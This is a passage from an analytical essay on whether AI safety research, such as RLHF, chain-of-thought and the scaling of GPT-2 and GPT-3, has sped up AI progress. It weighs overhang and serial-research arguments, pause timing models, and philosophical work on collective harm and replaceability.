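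The incentives Nielsen describes also give us reason to doubt that safety researchers made much difference. If chatbots have to behave well before anyone will buy them, companies would have paid somebody to make them behave, whether or not that person worried about catastrophe. Nielsen suggests that Tay's failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Tay's failure may help explain why companies adopted RLHF, but it doesn't explain where the method came from, since Christiano first wrote about the idea the year before Tay, and he and his colleagues first tested it on games and simulated robots.

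Nielsen's claim also fits some kinds of alignment work better than others. Customers want a chatbot that is polite and does what they ask, but most will never find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Nielsen notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, appears to have put few or no safeguards against this in its models, which still became popular. He also counts interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as work that makes AI easier to commercialise, but his examples, RLHF and Constitutional AI, are both ways of training models.

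### Chain-of-thought prompting

If safety researchers can speed up AI by publishing useful ideas, they might also slow it down by withholding them. Conjecture thought the history of chain-of-thought prompting showed this. By its account, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began to train models to write out their reasoning. Conjecture wrote that the delay between discovery and public knowledge had "drastically slowed down progress".

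Christiano rejected this in the comments on Conjecture's post. He thought the technique caught on when models became good enough to use it, around the time of PaLM, a large model that Google announced in 2022. He wrote that people in the labs had often discussed it and that it was the obvious thing to try on math problems. He estimated that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. He also asked what training models to reason in this way had achieved, since he did not think it was part of ChatGPT. Conjecture replied that several sources had told it the AI Dungeon story, and that Google had used the technique in PaLM.

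Conjecture was right that the technique would be important, since OpenAI and later Anthropic trained models to reason at length. But keeping an important technique secret may not delay it if the laboratories find it themselves. Christiano's account of what the laboratories knew is first-hand for OpenAI up to 2021, though neither side produced documents. The next step, training a model on the chains of thought that led it to correct answers, was public by May 2024 at the latest, when Patel described it to Schulman as an idea already in circulation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months later.

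### The scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Christiano commented on Conjecture's post that deliberate acceleration is "a way bigger deal" than the side effects of safety work. The main case is OpenAI's training of large language models.

Karen Hao's history of OpenAI traces the company's scaling of language models partly to RLHF. Amodei wanted to try human feedback on something more serious than simulated robots, so he needed a language model good enough to discuss human values with people. GPT-1 was too limited, so he and Radford worked on larger models, up to GPT-2 with its 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual increase. Amodei thought OpenAI would have a longer lead if it scaled up as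 fast as possible but did not release the model immediately. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020.

RLHF gave safety researchers a reason to want larger language models, and this may have sped up AI more than RLHF's later use in ChatGPT did. Christiano guesses that his own part in RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That guess doesn't include the work his colleagues did partly to get a model worth training with RLHF.

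Amodei and several others who worked on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic in 2021. Critics of the founders argue that no other company was ready to train language models on that scale. They also point out that an improved GPT-2 helped persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and that the future founders let any competitor read their "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

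Hao's reporting partly supports them. After GPT-3, the head of Google's research division proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, and Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. But DeepMind put more resources into language models soon after GPT-3. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman each had their own reasons to scale up. Without Amodei's group, OpenAI would probably have scaled more slowly, but it is unlikely to have stopped.

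Defenders of Anthropic concede much of this. One accepted that the release of GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI with no direct benefit to safety, and that Anthropic's leaders had brought powerful AI significantly nearer. He still thought it better for people who worry about the risks to work at the leading companies than to leave those companies to people who don't. He also thought an ordinary employee had very little effect on the timing. Christiano expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, but felt "significant unease" about the plan and said he would not pursue it himself.

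### What would have happened otherwise?

Nobody can rerun these years without the safety researchers, and the available guesses are about different things.

| If this had not happened | Whose guess | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
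| The founding of OpenAI | Critics of Anthropic's founders | at least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT |

The last guess is not comparable with the others because it is about the first popular chatbot, while they are about powerful AI. Chips and research would have kept improving during a delay to the chatbot, so later progress would probably have been faster. The table does not include the number needed for the adding-up argument, which is the delay if everyone with safety motives had stayed out of both RLHF and scaling.

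Anthropic's early restraint is the closest thing to an experiment in holding back. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by months at most. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and ChatGPT relied on methods that they and their colleagues had helped develop there. The case therefore shows how little one group can achieve by holding back alone, but not what would have happened if the founders and their colleagues had all held back from the start.

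In that case, Google might have produced the first popular chatbot. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and Schulman recalled that its chatbots Meena and LaMDA were very good at conversation, though mostly for entertainment. Google could perhaps have released a useful assistant within a year of when OpenAI actually did, but its leaders' caution before ChatGPT suggests it might have taken much longer.

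The delay would probably have been shorter for RLHF than for scaling. Any company that tried to sell a language model would soon have found that it ignored instructions and offended people, and would have looked for a fix. Scaling required spending a lot of money before anyone knew whether it would pay off, and few companies were willing to do that before ChatGPT.

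## Is faster AI progress always a harm?

The adding-up argument assumes each small acceleration does some harm. Christiano agreed that speeding up AI is generally bad, but he thought later events undo part of the harm, and that faster progress had probably been good until about 2020. If he was right, the total harm could be much smaller than one would estimate by adding up the days of acceleration.

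### The overhang argument

An overhang is AI capability that people could get from existing resources but haven't yet, so it may arrive abruptly later. For example, a model might be able to solve problems that nobody has worked out how to prompt it to solve, or companies might be able to afford much larger training runs than any they have tried. Christiano warned that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He made the same argument about spending, saying he would rather powerful AI arrived when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase.

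In the comments under Conjecture's post, he put illustrative numbers on this:

1. Some piece of work makes AI look a year more advanced today, so a year of the early period is lost.
2. Slower processes, such as building chip factories, hold progress back later on, so powerful AI arrives only half a year sooner.
3. The world has lost a year far from danger and gained half a year close to it.
4. A year close to danger is worth twice as much, because researchers have more relevant systems to study and the rest of the world is adapting. The gain then equals the loss.

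More generally, if a share r of the lost time comes back as late years, and a late year is worth m early years, each early year lost is a net loss of 1 − r × m early years. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and only the last two years count as close to danger.

| | Early years | Late years | Value if late years count double | Value if all years count the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 8 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
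| One year lost, half a year returned | 7 | 2.5 | 12 | 9.5 |
| One year lost, nothing returned | 7 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

Christiano suspected that late time might be worth more than twice as much as early time. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though he put the average difference lower. If late time is worth ten times as much (m = 10), regaining about five weeks of the lost year is enough to break even.

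Conjecture objected that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Shah answered that this was Christiano's own point: new capabilities leave less time for alignment research, but they also reduce overhangs, and one has to weigh the two effects.

The objection that the later slowdown may not come is harder to answer. A commenter who worked at OpenAI said that closing an overhang would clearly be good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early left later progress unchanged. That condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract money, if people learn from using better models, or if the overhang was the only thing holding back AGI. The commenter imagined a button that would do half the remaining research at once and then halt research for as long as that work would have taken. Pressing it would be safe, but no real project includes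 such a halt.

Conjecture stressed the effect of demonstrations on investment, and ChatGPT supports this view. Christiano allowed for some extra investment in his half-year estimate, but he had no data to support that figure, and the preliminary AI Impacts data showed no slowdown after large advances.

He also thought the amount of time returned depends on what was holding progress back. Developers can adopt a prompting trick or a training method quickly, so they soon make up for not having thought of it earlier, but a shortage of chip factories takes years to fix. By this reasoning, a safety researcher does little lasting harm by publishing an idea others would soon have found, unless the idea leads to a product that brings in money for factories.

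### When did faster progress become harmful?

Christiano thought that faster progress probably switched from good to bad around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he guessed, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Developers would already have made the easy gains, so further scaling would have been slower and the world would have had longer to respond. Little useful preparation was happening before GPT-3, so faster progress then would not have cut much of it short.

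Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but thought it was GPT-2, in 2019, or whatever event made large language models the dominant approach. Conjecture considered that approach one of the worse ones for safety.

Whichever date is used, Christiano did much of his work on RLHF while faster progress was still good by his own estimate. But the acceleration people blame on RLHF came mostly through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after both dates. Whether an acceleration is harmful depends on when it takes effect, which a researcher may not be able to predict.

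Even for 2023, Christiano was unsure whether faster AI progress was harmful. He thought it fairly likely that he would later consider it beneficial, because really good safety work might begin only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

### Does alignment need long serial work?

Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Some researchers use this idea to defend their projects, saying the work advances alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares rejected this defence in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) because he thinks it treats all alignment research as interchangeable.

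He imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if the project also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

Soares was referring to work that requires new concepts. He thought researchers in fields such as physics and mathematics often build on a slightly wrong framework until a new generation learns it well enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such replacements, no number of researchers could complete them in five years. Research on how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. A commenter guessed that Soares thought building AGI, unlike aligning it, would need little or no further slow conceptual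 work.

If alignment does need long serial work, losing time does more harm, for two reasons. First, slow theoretical work needs the same number of years whenever it happens, so late years no longer count double. In the last column of the table, losing a year and getting half a year back leaves a net loss of half a year. Second, hiring more people cannot make up for the lost time. In Soares's example, losing one year does no harm and losing two is fatal, but nobody knows the real deadline, so every lost day has some chance of being decisive. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time from 15 to 35 years from now, bringing it a year closer would raise the probability of failure by 5 percentage points.

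Christiano was too dismissive in seeing no evidence for the claim. Soares did give examples, such as Einstein's theory of general relativity, but they show only that some research is like this. Christiano expected most useful safety work to come from people working with systems close to posing a risk, and much of that work can happen in parallel. A commenter on Soares's post noted that all his examples were mathematical or theoretical, whereas engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Their underlying disagreement was about what a solution would look like. If people can make AI safe enough through many practical improvements, Soares's 25-year pieces may not exist.

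AI agents might also make it easier to do research in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes research as limited by either the effort available or the ability to divide and coordinate it, whichever is scarcer. Teams of AI agents improve that ability. This could let alignment researchers do more in a short final period, but it would also help capabilities researchers, and it is unclear how much it would speed up the search for a new framework.

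The discussion of Soares's post also raised a difficulty for the overhang argument. One commenter thought that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and building strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. They suggested that keeping real systems close to the limits of current technology could lengthen this period. Another commenter asked why capabilities work by safety-minded people would not bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning. If it does, the period stays the same length and does not make up for the time lost before it begins.

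### The case for working at the frontier

The most ambitious defence of acceleration is that safety-minded people should help to build the strongest AI systems. Hobbhahn and Räuker described a view on which safety-minded people should control the best technology and decide who gets access to it. This view is more plausible if other developers are reckless and would change their behaviour to get access. It is less plausible if methods leak, or if others start working on something once it has been shown to be possible.

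One reason to work at the frontier is access to strong models. Weaker models may not have some of the problems researchers need to study, and some tools may not work on them. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gave an example from image recognition. The features a small network learns from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, but those a deep network learns from a large set of photographs are mostly understandable. Hobbhahn and Räuker were wary of this argument for working at the frontier. They compared speeding up AI just to test safety methods on stronger models to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

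Another reason is the influence a leading AI company can have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a large funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks a leading company can set good industry norms, study alignment in the strongest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He judges that these benefits probably outweigh Anthropic's contribution to racing and acceleration, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

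He did not think his decision depended on the company doing more good than harm. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, but a particular person's work can counteract it. Whether Anthropic should exist is therefore a separate question from whether a safety researcher should work there.

The third reason is that a safer company could use a lead over its rivals to slow down at the critical time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Suppose a company gains a six-month lead by bringing the frontier forward six months, and later pauses for six months. It has exchanged six months now for six months later, which is a good trade if the later months are more valuable. This fails if rivals copy the company's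 methods and catch up, or if the company does not pause.

Anthropic's incentives make a pause doubtful. Carlsmith distrusts plans that rely on Anthropic acting safely even when doing so would cripple its business. He notes that Anthropic at first took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, but later stopped. In 2023, Christiano viewed Anthropic favourably partly because he thought it accelerated AI much less than OpenAI, whose work he thought probably did more harm than good. That part of his case is now weaker.

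Carlsmith also conceded much to people who think safety researchers should stay away from AI companies. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to this, and believes a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. He worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and that its employees might speak less freely or come to share its views.

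One critic wrote that Carlsmith's post reads like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought he could do more good as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty. Carlsmith had argued that the world also needs technical safety work, partly because restraint is meant to buy time for it, and that people inside companies can support restraint too. This answers the claim that nobody should work at Anthropic, but it does not show that one more researcher would be more useful there than working on a treaty. Carlsmith chose not to discuss his own alternatives.

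### What is time near danger worth in 2026?

Christiano was comparing 2023 with a later period in which safety research would be much more productive. That period may now have begun. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But nobody has measured the effect on risk.

If a day of safety research is already about as valuable today as it will be later, then speeding up AI by a day now loses half a day of research time, even if the other half is recovered later. This would make acceleration more harmful in 2026 than in Christiano's 2023 example. His argument still holds if safety research is about to become much more productive again.

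Gan's economic model shows how the value of time might change near the end. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements: the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). A 75 per cent chance is a hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing development, per month of pause, is

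v = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. (This m has nothing to do with the m in the overhang argument.) At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month pause would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

The value falls over the period and becomes negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is already dangerous, so waiting is risky, and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. In this scenario the earliest months are the most valuable, the opposite of what we would expect from Christiano's argument.

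Gan also tested a 12-month pause under assumptions closer to Christiano's. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models, the best time to start the pause is month 9, but waiting until then only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 27 per cent.

Gan's model suggests that "later is better" stops being true at some point. This does not refute Christiano, who was comparing 2023 with the last years before catastrophe. He would count even the first of Gan's 18 months as late, and he thought much safety work might become more than ten times as valuable, not three. The model also gives a rough idea of the size of an overhang. If the company pauses for 12 months from the start, moves research compute to safety, and then develops AI at the original pace,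 the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent. If it instead pauses from month 1.5 and then uses the full research share of its larger stock of chips, the chance is 20 per cent. The overhang removes some of the pause's benefit, but most of it remains.

These figures depend on guesses about how productive safety research is. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research speeds up capabilities, and it gives no value to time before the 18 months begin. In the model, a discovery that made the period start a week sooner would therefore do no harm, but one that shortened the period could do a lot.

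Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that in many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This fits Christiano's view that time is especially useful when danger is close. But most of Bostrom's case for speed rests on the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. If people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone is above about 97 per cent. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he wrote in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

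In January 2026, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In another essay that year, he warned that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far off and that policy was at least a year behind. Gan reports that he has also argued for slowing capability gains to gain a year or two for safety work. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), nevertheless called both Amodei and Bostrom accelerationists and described that position as abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Amodei's overall position poorly, because he also supports slowing down. His plan depends on democracies having a large enough lead to make time for safety work and still stay ahead.

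### If some accelerations do good

Suppose 100 projects each bring dangerous AI forward by a day. If each day does one unit of harm, the total is 100 units. If 60 of the projects do a unit of harm and 40 do a unit of good, the net harm is 20 units. Stopping them all would prevent 60 units of harm but also lose 40 units of good, so it would be better to find out which projects do harm.

Even Soares thinks projects differ in this way. He supports some theoretical research that could advance capabilities, because he expects it to contribute to the slow conceptual work he considers essential. His condition is that researchers avoid publishing results likely to bring AGI much closer.

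Often nobody knows whether a given acceleration does harm or good. Most of the answers depend on the same facts: how much of the lost time is regained later, how productive safety research will become, and whether alignment needs decades of serial work. If Soares is right about serial work, nearly all of the 100 projects may be harmful. If the projects' effects were instead independent, and harm and good were equally likely, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 10 units in either direction.

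If there is a 60 per cent chance that all 100 projects do harm and a 40 per cent chance that they all do good, the expected harm is again 20 units, but the actual result would be either 100 units of harm or 100 units of good. Each researcher would expect their own project to do only a fifth of a unit of harm, and could learn little about that harm by studying the project alone. Evidence about the shared facts would be much more useful, because it could change the assessment of all 100 projects.

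## Does a contribution count if it changes almost nothing?

Researchers who speed up AI make the same two excuses as people who drive, skip elections or buy factory-farmed meat, that their own part is tiny and that someone else would have done it anyway. Moral philosophers have argued about both excuses since the 1970s. The hard cases are those in which many acts together do great harm, yet no single act seems wrong when judged by its consequences. Julia Nefsky calls this the Problem of Collective Harm. It is hardest for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and most arguments about acceleration are also based on the outcomes of research.

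### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit described five mistakes people make when they count the effects of what they do:

1. They give each member of a group an equal share of what the group brings about.
2. They consider only the effects of a single act, and ignore what a set of acts does together.
3. They ignore small chances.
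4. They ignore small effects on very many people.
5. They ignore effects that are too small to perceive.

The claim that "my part is tiny" usually involves one of the last three. Parfit's best-known example against it is the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine, causing severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers act just as wrongly as before.

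Parfit took the idea from Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In Glover's story, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single baked bean from each of a hundred bowls. Every villager still goes hungry, though no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concluded that we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did slight, imperceptible harm to large numbers of people.

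Parfit later decided that he had been wrong about the second mistake. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to" the effects of what people do together. He now thought the effects of single acts were enough, provided that people counted all of them, including small chances and small effects on many people. He still thought it was useful in practice to think about the group, because this helps people take seriously a harm they find hard to picture.

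If Parfit's later view is right, Conjecture's remark that marginal accelerations "add up" reminds researchers to count the effects of their own work properly, but it gives them no additional reason to hold back.

### Can a harm be too small to matter?

Some philosophers think that each torturer does no harm. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a change that nobody can feel seems to make nothing worse. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that such cases are impossible. Suppose a victim is asked "Are you in pain?" after each of a thousand switches is turned on. The answer is no before the first switch and yes after the last. If no switch changed how the victim felt, the answer would never change, so at least one switch must make a perceptible difference.

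Nefsky objected to this argument in 2011, and Barnett summarises her objection in *No Free Lunch*. If Kagan's argument is about the pain itself, it resembles an ancient puzzle about vague words, in which similar reasoning implies that there must be one particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. Many philosophers don't accept that conclusion. If the argument is about the victim's answers, it assumes that people report their pain with perfect accuracy.

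Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replied that we only need to know whether one state is exactly as painful as another, not where pain begins. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Some switch must therefore make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell, just as two people can differ in height by less than anyone can see.

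Barnett's own argument avoids both of Nefsky's objections. In it, ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests moving to the top while everyone else moves down a step, leaving the canteens where they are. Each of the others loses only one drop, so if one drop can't affect anyone's suffering, the move helps one person a great deal and does the others no harm. But afterwards there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens. If the travellers are all alike, it is hard to see how their total suffering could have fallen, so a single drop must be able to matter. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthened this argument, but also suggested how someone who thinks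 a single drop can't matter could resist it.

Acceleration is easier to assess than pain, because a lost day can matter even if nobody feels it. The harm depends on whether safe methods are ready in time.

### Small chances of a large harm

Kagan distinguished cases where each act has an imperceptible effect from cases with thresholds, where most acts change nothing and a few change a great deal. His example of a threshold is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if one of them had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy one, he orders three crates, and any one of them could have prevented the third by staying away.

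Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. A customer who has no idea how many people will buy chickens has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of buyers whose size is an exact multiple of 25. If the group is that size, the purchase affects 25 chickens, so its expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The expected effect is the same for a crate of any size T, because 1/T × T is also one.

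A similar calculation applies to a paper that improves the training of AI models. Suppose a company starts a large training run every 90 days, using the best methods known at the time. Publishing the paper a day earlier has a 1 in 90 chance of getting the method into an earlier run, in which case the company benefits from it 90 days sooner. Otherwise the extra day changes nothing, so on average the company benefits one day sooner.

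The deadline for alignment may be a single threshold. Suppose there will be a catastrophe if dangerously powerful AI arrives before safe methods are ready. Suppose too that these methods are equally likely to be ready on any of the 3,650 days in a ten-year period, and that the AI arrives at some point within it. Bringing the AI forward by one day makes a difference only if the methods would have been ready just in time, on the day that was lost. The probability of this is 1/3,650, or about 0.027 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

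8,000,000,000 × 1/3,650 ≈ 2.2 million.

On the same assumptions, an hour of acceleration causes about 91,000 expected deaths. Anyone who accepts these assumptions cannot dismiss an hour as too small to count.

We have to count safety progress on the same scale, because if we counted only the acceleration, almost any useful research would look extremely harmful. Having safe methods ready a day earlier prevents 2.2 million expected deaths, for the same reason that a day of acceleration causes them. A project that brings dangerous AI forward by an hour and safe methods forward by two hours would save about 91,000 lives in expectation. This assumes that a day of acceleration does as much harm as a day of safety progress does good. If acceleration did ten times as much harm, the project would have to bring safe methods forward by ten hours to break even.

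Some people will distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by billions of lives. Here, the lost day makes no difference in 3,649 cases out of 3,650. Kagan assumed that we should avoid acts with bad expected results, but left open why we should when most of them turn out to be harmless. But someone who ignores small chances of harm should also ignore small chances of doing good. Most individual safety projects would then be hard to justify, since few are likely to determine whether a catastrophe happens.

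### When one contribution does less than the average

In these examples, the expected harm of one contribution equals the average harm, meaning the total harm divided by the number of contributions. With thresholds, this depends on two conditions:

- **Position:** As far as the person knows, the total is equally likely to be anywhere between one threshold and the next.
- **Size:** The harm done at each threshold is proportional to the number of contributions needed to reach it.

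Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to reject these assumptions. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one customer's expected effect to be one shirt, that customer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts. The real chance is far smaller, because sales have never come close to 18,000.

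Budolfson thinks the meat trade has similar buffers. Shops and wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food or animal feed, so a small change in sales may never reach the farm. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds. Many raise as many animals as they can afford and feed them less when conditions are bad.

Hedden accepts the T-shirt example but doubts that real markets are much like it. He argues that buffers only move thresholds further apart, and that crossing one of these rarer thresholds may have a larger effect. Lower profits can also discourage ranchers from investing in later years. In the example, we know where Richard's threshold is and how many shirts he usually sells, but even experts in the meat industry could not say where the long-run thresholds are. Hedden adds that the expected effect of a purchase can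 be far below the average effect and still matter. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected increase of only 0.01 chickens is enough to make buying one wrong.

The same disagreement arises over voting. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122 million voters, each with a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion. One vote for that candidate has an expected value of about 10⁻²⁶⁴⁹ dollars. The figure is so small because the example assumes that the 50.5 per cent probability is known for certain. The expected lead is then about 1.2 million votes, some 110 times the typical random variation, so a tie is practically impossible.

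Barnett (2020) argues in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that one vote often has at least a 1 in N chance of being decisive, where N is the number of citizens. He thinks this is realistic when each candidate has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. For example, suppose the underdog has a 10 per cent chance, half of it from narrow wins with 50 to 55 per cent of the vote. That puts a 5 per cent probability on a twentieth of the possible results. If a tie is at least as likely as any of these narrow wins, its probability is at least about one divided by the number of voters. For someone who cares equally about everyone, voting is then worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the burden of voting. The factor of two comes from assuming that a coin toss settles a tie.

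For AI, the position condition depends on how sure we are about the two dates. In this table, a bell curve describes our uncertainty about when safe methods will be ready, and the deaths are again out of 8 billion people.

| When safe methods will be ready | Added chance of catastrophe from one day of acceleration | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on any day in the ten years | 1 in 3,650 | 2.2 million |
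| Probably about 5 years before the deadline, with a standard deviation of 5 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1.1 million |
| Probably about 5 years before the deadline, with a standard deviation of 1 year | 1 in 250 million | 33 |

The last row is like the T-shirt example, because we would know we were far from the threshold. But nobody can predict to within a year or so when alignment will be solved or when dangerous AI will arrive, so the first two rows are much closer to our real position. The harm would also be small if we were confident safe methods would come far too late, but then a day of safety progress would do equally little good.

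The conclusion depends more on uncertainty for AI acceleration than for buying chicken. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes thresholds that recur from those that occur only once. A butcher reorders repeatedly, so another threshold is always fairly close. A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so a small contribution matters only if we might be near that one threshold.

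A piece of research may also fail to bring dangerous AI closer because something else is limiting progress. If a company already has good methods and is waiting for chips, another improvement may not bring its next model forward at all. A researcher who has evidence of such a bottleneck has good reason to expect little harm, but the small size of a contribution is a poor excuse by itself. The bottleneck also has to last, and a better method may weaken it by letting the company do more with the chips it has or by attracting money for more of them.

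### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Glover also considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone equally capable would otherwise take it. The scientist's contribution may be large, but the excuse is that refusing would not prevent the harm.

Kagan accepts this excuse when the facts support it. If a customer knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, becoming the 67th buyer harms no chickens, and a consequentialist has no objection. Chappell (2020) agrees in *When is inefficacy objectionable* that refusing to join in achieves nothing if everyone else is certain to bring about the harm, and places the fault with the others rather than with the moral theory.

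Researchers are rarely so certain. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will publish the same method within a week, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody will publish it for two years. The most likely head start is a week, but the expected head start is

0.9 × 7 days + 0.1 × 730 days ≈ 79 days.

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely case. A researcher who thinks only about the rival's probable paper is ignoring a small chance, which is Parfit's third mistake. This gives some support to Conjecture's warning that what seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others.

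Even when someone else would certainly have made the same contribution, they would often have made it later. In the argument over ChatGPT's effect on investment, Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term". He wrote under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment had been moved forward in time, and by how much. This is the right way to count, but having only brought a harm forward is not in itself an excuse. Everyone dies eventually, so a murderer also only brings a death forward. Parfit thought killing was wrong only if it shortened the victim's life, and most murders shorten it by years. For a training method, we need to know how much earlier the method arrives and how much earlier dangerous AI arrives as a result. The second number will normally be smaller, because progress depends on many other things.

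If the replacement acts at the same moment, nothing comes sooner. Parfit imagined two men who shoot him simultaneously, each with a shot that would have killed him. The outcome is overdetermined, and neither man makes it worse by shooting. He compared three versions:

- **Coincidence:** Neither man knows about the other. Each expects to shorten Parfit's life, so each acts wrongly given what he has reason to believe.
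- **Collusion:** The men agree beforehand that both will shoot. Each acts wrongly in agreeing, because the agreement makes it more likely that the other will shoot.
- **Foreknowledge:** Each knows that the other will shoot, though they have made no agreement. Neither expects to make things worse, so Parfit had to look at their motives to decide whether to blame them.

The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway is sound only in the last version. Two AI laboratories that independently develop the same method in secret are like the men in the first version, while two that encourage each other to go ahead are closer to the second. A laboratory that says "we will publish this anyway" may also help create the rival it later uses as an excuse.

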